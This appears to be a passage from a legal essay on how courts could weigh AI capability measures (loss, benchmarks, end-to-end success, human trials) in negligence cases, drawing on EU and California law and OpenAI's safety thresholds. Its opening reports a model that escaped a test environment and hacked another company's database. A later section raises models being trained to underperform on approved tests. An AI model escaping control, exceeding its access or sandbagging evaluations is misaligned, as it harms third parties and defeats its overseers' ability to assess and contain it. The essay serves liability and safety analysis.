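The research is more likely to matter in a case about hacking or biological weapons, where a company might plausibly say that its model's ability surprised it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database. A lawsuit over that incident would face a separate obstacle, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses. But if the lawsuit went ahead, OpenAI would have to explain what it thought the model could do when it built the test environment.

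## Which measure of capability should a court look at?

In the hospital case, the developer will tell the jury that its earlier models never got into the practice network. The patient may be able to reply that each model got further than the one before. Both statements can be true, because the developer is measuring end-to-end success and the patient is measuring steps completed. An expert could choose from at least seven measures of what a model can do. They differ in how closely they track the chance of injury, whether a developer can obtain them before release, how small a risk they can detect, and how much they depend on elicitation.

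| Measure | How closely does it track injury? | Available before release? | How small a risk can it reveal? | Dependence on elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | Barely | Yes, and developers can forecast it before training | None by itself, because it concerns no particular danger | None |
| Probability of the right answer | Weakly | Yes, if an expert has written out the answer | Very small, even one in a million | Slight |
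| Benchmark accuracy | Moderately at best | Yes | About 3 divided by the number of questions | Moderate |
| Success within several attempts | Closely, if attackers can retry | Yes, at a higher cost | About 3 divided by the total number of attempts | Heavy |
| Share of steps completed | Loosely, unless it also shows where attempts end | Yes, if the developer keeps records | It can reveal progress before any success, but not the size of the risk | Heavy |
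| End-to-end success | Very closely, if the target is realistic | Yes, once the model is nearly finished | About 3 divided by the number of attempts | Heavy |
| Improvement in human users in a controlled trial | Very closely, for misuse by people | Sometimes, because trials are slow | Only large effects, unless the trial is huge | Heavy, and it also depends on the users' skill |

The 3 comes from a rule of thumb. If a model averages three successes in *n* attempts, then *n* attempts have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one success.

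Loss is the easiest measure to obtain and probably the least useful to a jury. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning tests. The models' loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with their test scores, whereas a combination of measures taken from expert solutions reached 0.81.

End-to-end success is the measure at the other extreme, and developers can obtain results on it before releasing a model. According to Constantin, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model.

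In a controlled trial, researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. This comes closest to what a jury needs for factual cause, because the jury must decide whether the stranger would have got into the hospital's network without the model. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI develops early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a machine-written summary, OpenAI found that access to GPT-4 made biology experts and students only slightly more accurate on tasks related to biological threats, and the difference was not statistically significant. Such a result does not rule out an important effect, because small trials often miss them. Suppose that 10 percent of novices can break into a practice network with a search engine and 20 percent can with a model. A trial with 50 people in each group would fail to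 find a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten.

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is under every measure in the table except loss. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the company's tests as a lower bound on the model's ability, because different prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more.

Depending on the measure, an expert could accurately tell a jury that GPT-6 Astra was a leap over GPT-5.6 Sol, a steady improvement or no advance at all. The share of attempts that ended in a complete takeover of Zero Energy rose from none to all. Irregular found that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench roughly doubled, from 27 to 59 percent. Neither model solved anything on the hardest tier of Irregular's FrontierCyber, which involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

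### Does the test measure what people say it measures?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies it to language models. AI researchers often treat a model's score on a set of maths problems as if it were mathematical ability, but the score can be high because the model saw the problems in training, or low because someone marked the answers wrongly. Small changes to the problems, such as using different names, can also change the score a good deal.

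The thesis also gives experts reason for caution when they combine many benchmarks into one figure for general ability. When its author fitted the usual statistical model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the dominant factor seemed to reflect mostly the models' size. A witness who testified on that basis that a model had high general ability might be telling the jury little more than that the model was big.

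In the hospital case, the ability at issue is roughly helping an unskilled person get into a badly protected network. If the engineers' practice network was much better protected than the hospital's, their test measured that ability poorly, even if they scored it correctly.

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's deep research model could browse the web, and in hacking exercises it sometimes came across published solutions. OpenAI calls this contamination, since the model can get the answer without the skill the exercise is meant to measure. Even when OpenAI counted the contaminated attempts as successes, the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Counting them is sensible when the score still falls below the threshold. If it didn't, the developer would have to work out how much of the score reflected the model's skill. But a criminal can search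 the web too, so a model that finds a published attack on a hospital's out-of-date software has done something dangerous, even if it took little skill.

American federal courts have a similar requirement for expert evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that scientific testimony must fit the issue the jury must decide. An expert who relies on a benchmark should therefore be ready to show that the score is related to break-ins, for instance by showing that earlier models with higher scores also took over more practice networks.

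### What laws and companies measure

Lawmakers have already had to choose measures. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU AI Act identifies general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model counts if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that rule, training DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, a seventeenth of the threshold.

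A developer knows how much computing power it plans to use before training starts, and poor testing cannot lower that figure. But computing power is even less closely tied to injury than training loss is, because two companies can use the same amount and get models of very different quality. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark results, autonomy, the size of the model and its data, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what combination of abilities would be enough for designation.

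California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it defines "catastrophic risk" by the harm a model could cause. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it.

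So for weapons, the statute covers help the model gives people, which a controlled trial could measure. For cyberattacks, it covers what the model does more or less alone, and the natural measure is end-to-end success. The hospital break-in might fall outside the definition if the stranger supervised the model closely, and a single injury is far below the threshold of 50. Neither point would defeat a negligence claim, because negligence law protects individuals from much smaller risks.

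OpenAI's thresholds also vary with the type of danger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. In cybersecurity, it can reach High either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which does not require a complete attack. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

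A company also has to decide what to do when it is unsure. In July 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity, partly because the model, despite a large computing budget, had failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity in any of several widely used, well-protected programs. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its upcoming Astra model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had reached Critical. Under that standard, the hospital developer's 150 failures would not have been enough, because fifty failures could not rule out a success rate of several percent even for the models it had tested.

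None of these thresholds settles what reasonable care is, but a jury may give them weight. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have some legal force through negligence law. They cite a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which a court found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radio receivers, although most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for relying on a poor measure even if every other developer used it.

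American courts generally admit a company's own rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard. This approach is sensible for AI developers because, if a developer's threshold fixed its legal duty, the developer could reduce its liability by raising the threshold.

### A warning about biology

OpenAI's statements about biology are the best public example of a company warning of a dangerous ability before announcing that a model had it. In its "on the cusp" warning in February 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the threshold soon. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

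OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). That was only about five months after the company's first warning. OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*. In June 2026, it announced that it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models the same way. Counting from the first warning to that announcement gives 16 months, which overstates how early the warning came.

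Nor did the 2026 announcement mean that OpenAI had proved the threshold was met. The fuller system card of July explains that the company had four indicative tests for High and that GPT-5.6 passed the mark on three:

| Test | What the model has to do | Mark | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem, and no false one | 31% | 55.5% |
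| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures written by experts | 36.4% | 48.0% |

OpenAI thought that two of the three tests GPT-5.6 passed might have become too easy to be informative. It decided that the models should "precautionarily" count as High, but said that laboratory trials with people might change this conclusion.

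This is a problem of construct validity. The threshold concerns whether a novice in a laboratory does better with the model's help, but all four tests measure how well the model answers questions. A model could give excellent advice that a novice lacks the manual skill to follow. It could also fail a difficult exam and still supply the one hint that a novice needs. OpenAI had been planning the more direct measurement for some time, and its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions trials of how well novices do on harmless laboratory tasks.

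Harm can be foreseeable without confirmation that a model crossed the threshold, so the doubt about 2026 hardly weakens the February 2025 warning as evidence for someone injured by a biological weapon. The doubt would matter if the plaintiff treated the label "High" as an admission that the model could help a novice. OpenAI would answer that it had applied the label out of caution. A court should take that answer seriously, because companies will take fewer precautions if they expect juries to treat each one as an admission.

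When OpenAI set the threshold for one of its Critical biology tests, on designing proteins, it reasoned that errors compound over the steps of an experiment, so a single unreliable step can hold back a whole project. It therefore expected the important change in ability to come only when the success rate at each step was fairly high. This is much the same arithmetic as in the hypothetical 20-step hacking attack, and a leading developer was using it by July 2026.

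### The 20-step attack as evidence

Suppose a developer trains three models in succession, whose chances of success at each step of that attack are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. It tests each of the first two ten times on the whole attack. It then releases the third without testing it, and a stranger uses it to break into a hospital.

All 20 attempts by the two earlier models would probably fail. The chance of that is about 97 percent. To find out how much ten failures can show about a model, an expert can look for the success rate *P* at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

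$$(1-P)^{10} = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = 1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Zero successes in ten attempts are therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. (The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, gives 28 percent.) The 26 percent figure is 80 times the true rate of the 0.75 model and twice that of the 0.90 model. The 0.90 model would fail all ten attempts about 27 percent of the time. Ten failures can't reliably distinguish a model that would very rarely get into a hospital's network from one that would do so in one attempt out of eight.

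Other measures would have given the developer more to go on:

| Measure | 0.60 model | 0.75 model | 0.90 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right action at each step | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average share of steps completed before a failure | 7.5% | 15% | 40% |
| End-to-end success | 0.004% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Success within ten attempts | 0.04% | 3% | 73% |
| Success with a skilled user who can repair two failures | 0.4% | 9% | 68% |

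The first row assumes that the probability a model gives to the right action is also its chance of completing the step. If so, the developer could have made the two forecasts described earlier, that the new model would complete 3 percent or 12 percent of attacks. Hu and colleagues' formula gives about 4 percent if each model is larger than the last by the same factor. Even at 3 percent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would very probably succeed at least once.

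The share of steps completed would have given a weaker signal. With ten attempts per model, the 0.75 model would score higher than the 0.60 model almost nine times in ten, but the difference would often be small enough to attribute to chance. An engineer could get a much clearer answer by starting each model at each of the 20 steps, ten times per step. Those 200 attempts per model would give success rates near 60 and 75 percent, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

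The developer would have learned from pre-training loss that its models were getting better at predicting text. Benchmark accuracy would have depended entirely on the questions. It could have risen steadily on a benchmark of single hacking tasks but would have stayed at zero on a benchmark of whole attacks.

The developer would have needed far more attempts to see the 0.75 model succeed at all. A thousand attempts would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one success. At $85 each, the price of AISI's long runs with two Claude models, they would have cost $85,000. That is little for a company that trains such models, but more than most engineers would think of spending on a test that had just failed ten times.

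A trial with skilled users would probably have given the clearest early warning. If skilled users almost never got in by themselves, and 9 percent got in with the 0.75 model, a trial with 50 of them would almost certainly have included a success. The developer would have learned that experts could do harm with its model one generation before anyone could. Although the trial would not have measured what the stranger could do, it would have made it very hard to argue that nobody could foresee a criminal using the next model to attack a hospital.

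The number of attempts also matters for factual cause, because a patient has to prove that the test would more likely than not have revealed the danger. Suppose the jury decides that a careful developer would have given the new model ten attempts. The 0.90 model would have had a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the patient can meet that burden. But if the new model's success rate were 5 percent, ten attempts would reveal the danger only 40 percent of the time. The developer could then admit that it was careless and still win, because the test it skipped would probably have found nothing. With ten attempts, the patient can prove cause only if the model's success rate is at least 6.7 percent. With fifty, 1.4 percent is enough, so the patient's lawyer should care how large a test reasonable care required.

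### Should one measure decide every element?

A judge might want to use one measure for duty, breach and proximate cause. Developers would then know in advance what to test, and insurers would know what to look at. It would also stop experts from picking a measure after the accident to suit their client. If a court had to choose one, end-to-end success would be the strongest candidate, since it is closest to the injury and easiest for a jury to understand.

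End-to-end success would be a bad test of duty. In states where judges consider foreseeability when deciding duty, a developer could cite 150 failures and ask for dismissal before a jury heard how little they proved. Pre-training loss would also be a bad test, because it improves with nearly every larger model, and a judge who relied on it might find every kind of harm foreseeable. Duty concerns broad categories of conduct, and under the Third Restatement a court would not normally need any of these measures to find a duty.

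Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done before release. A measure is useful if it is available by then and can reveal a small risk, even if it is only loosely correlated with injury. A rising partial-credit score can justify an inexpensive test but not cancelling a release, so the jury may need different measures for different precautions. OpenAI similarly attaches different safeguards to its High and Critical capability levels.

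Scores from before the release matter much less for proximate cause. The record of what the model did in the attack is usually the best evidence of whether the harm came from the risk that made the release careless.

A single measure would also go out of date. OpenAI built its current set of hacking exercises from 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7 percent on the set. A measure that a court approved in one case could be useless for the models in a later case. Developers might train their models to do badly on the approved test, or put little effort into drawing out their full abilities.

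It makes more sense to keep the risk the same throughout the case and let the measures vary. Section 29 of the Restatement supports this approach. If the patient says at the breach stage that the developer should have guarded against criminals using the model to break into computer networks, that must also be the risk at the proximate cause stage. Within that limit, an expert could use completed steps to show what the engineers should have suspected, end-to-end tests to show what they would have found, and records of the attack to show what the model contributed.

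This would leave the experts some room to pick the measure that suits them, though less if the judge favours measures in use before the release. The developer should not benefit from that preference if it chose a poor measure when better ones were inexpensive and well known. The owners of the tugs without radios were held liable for a similar failure.
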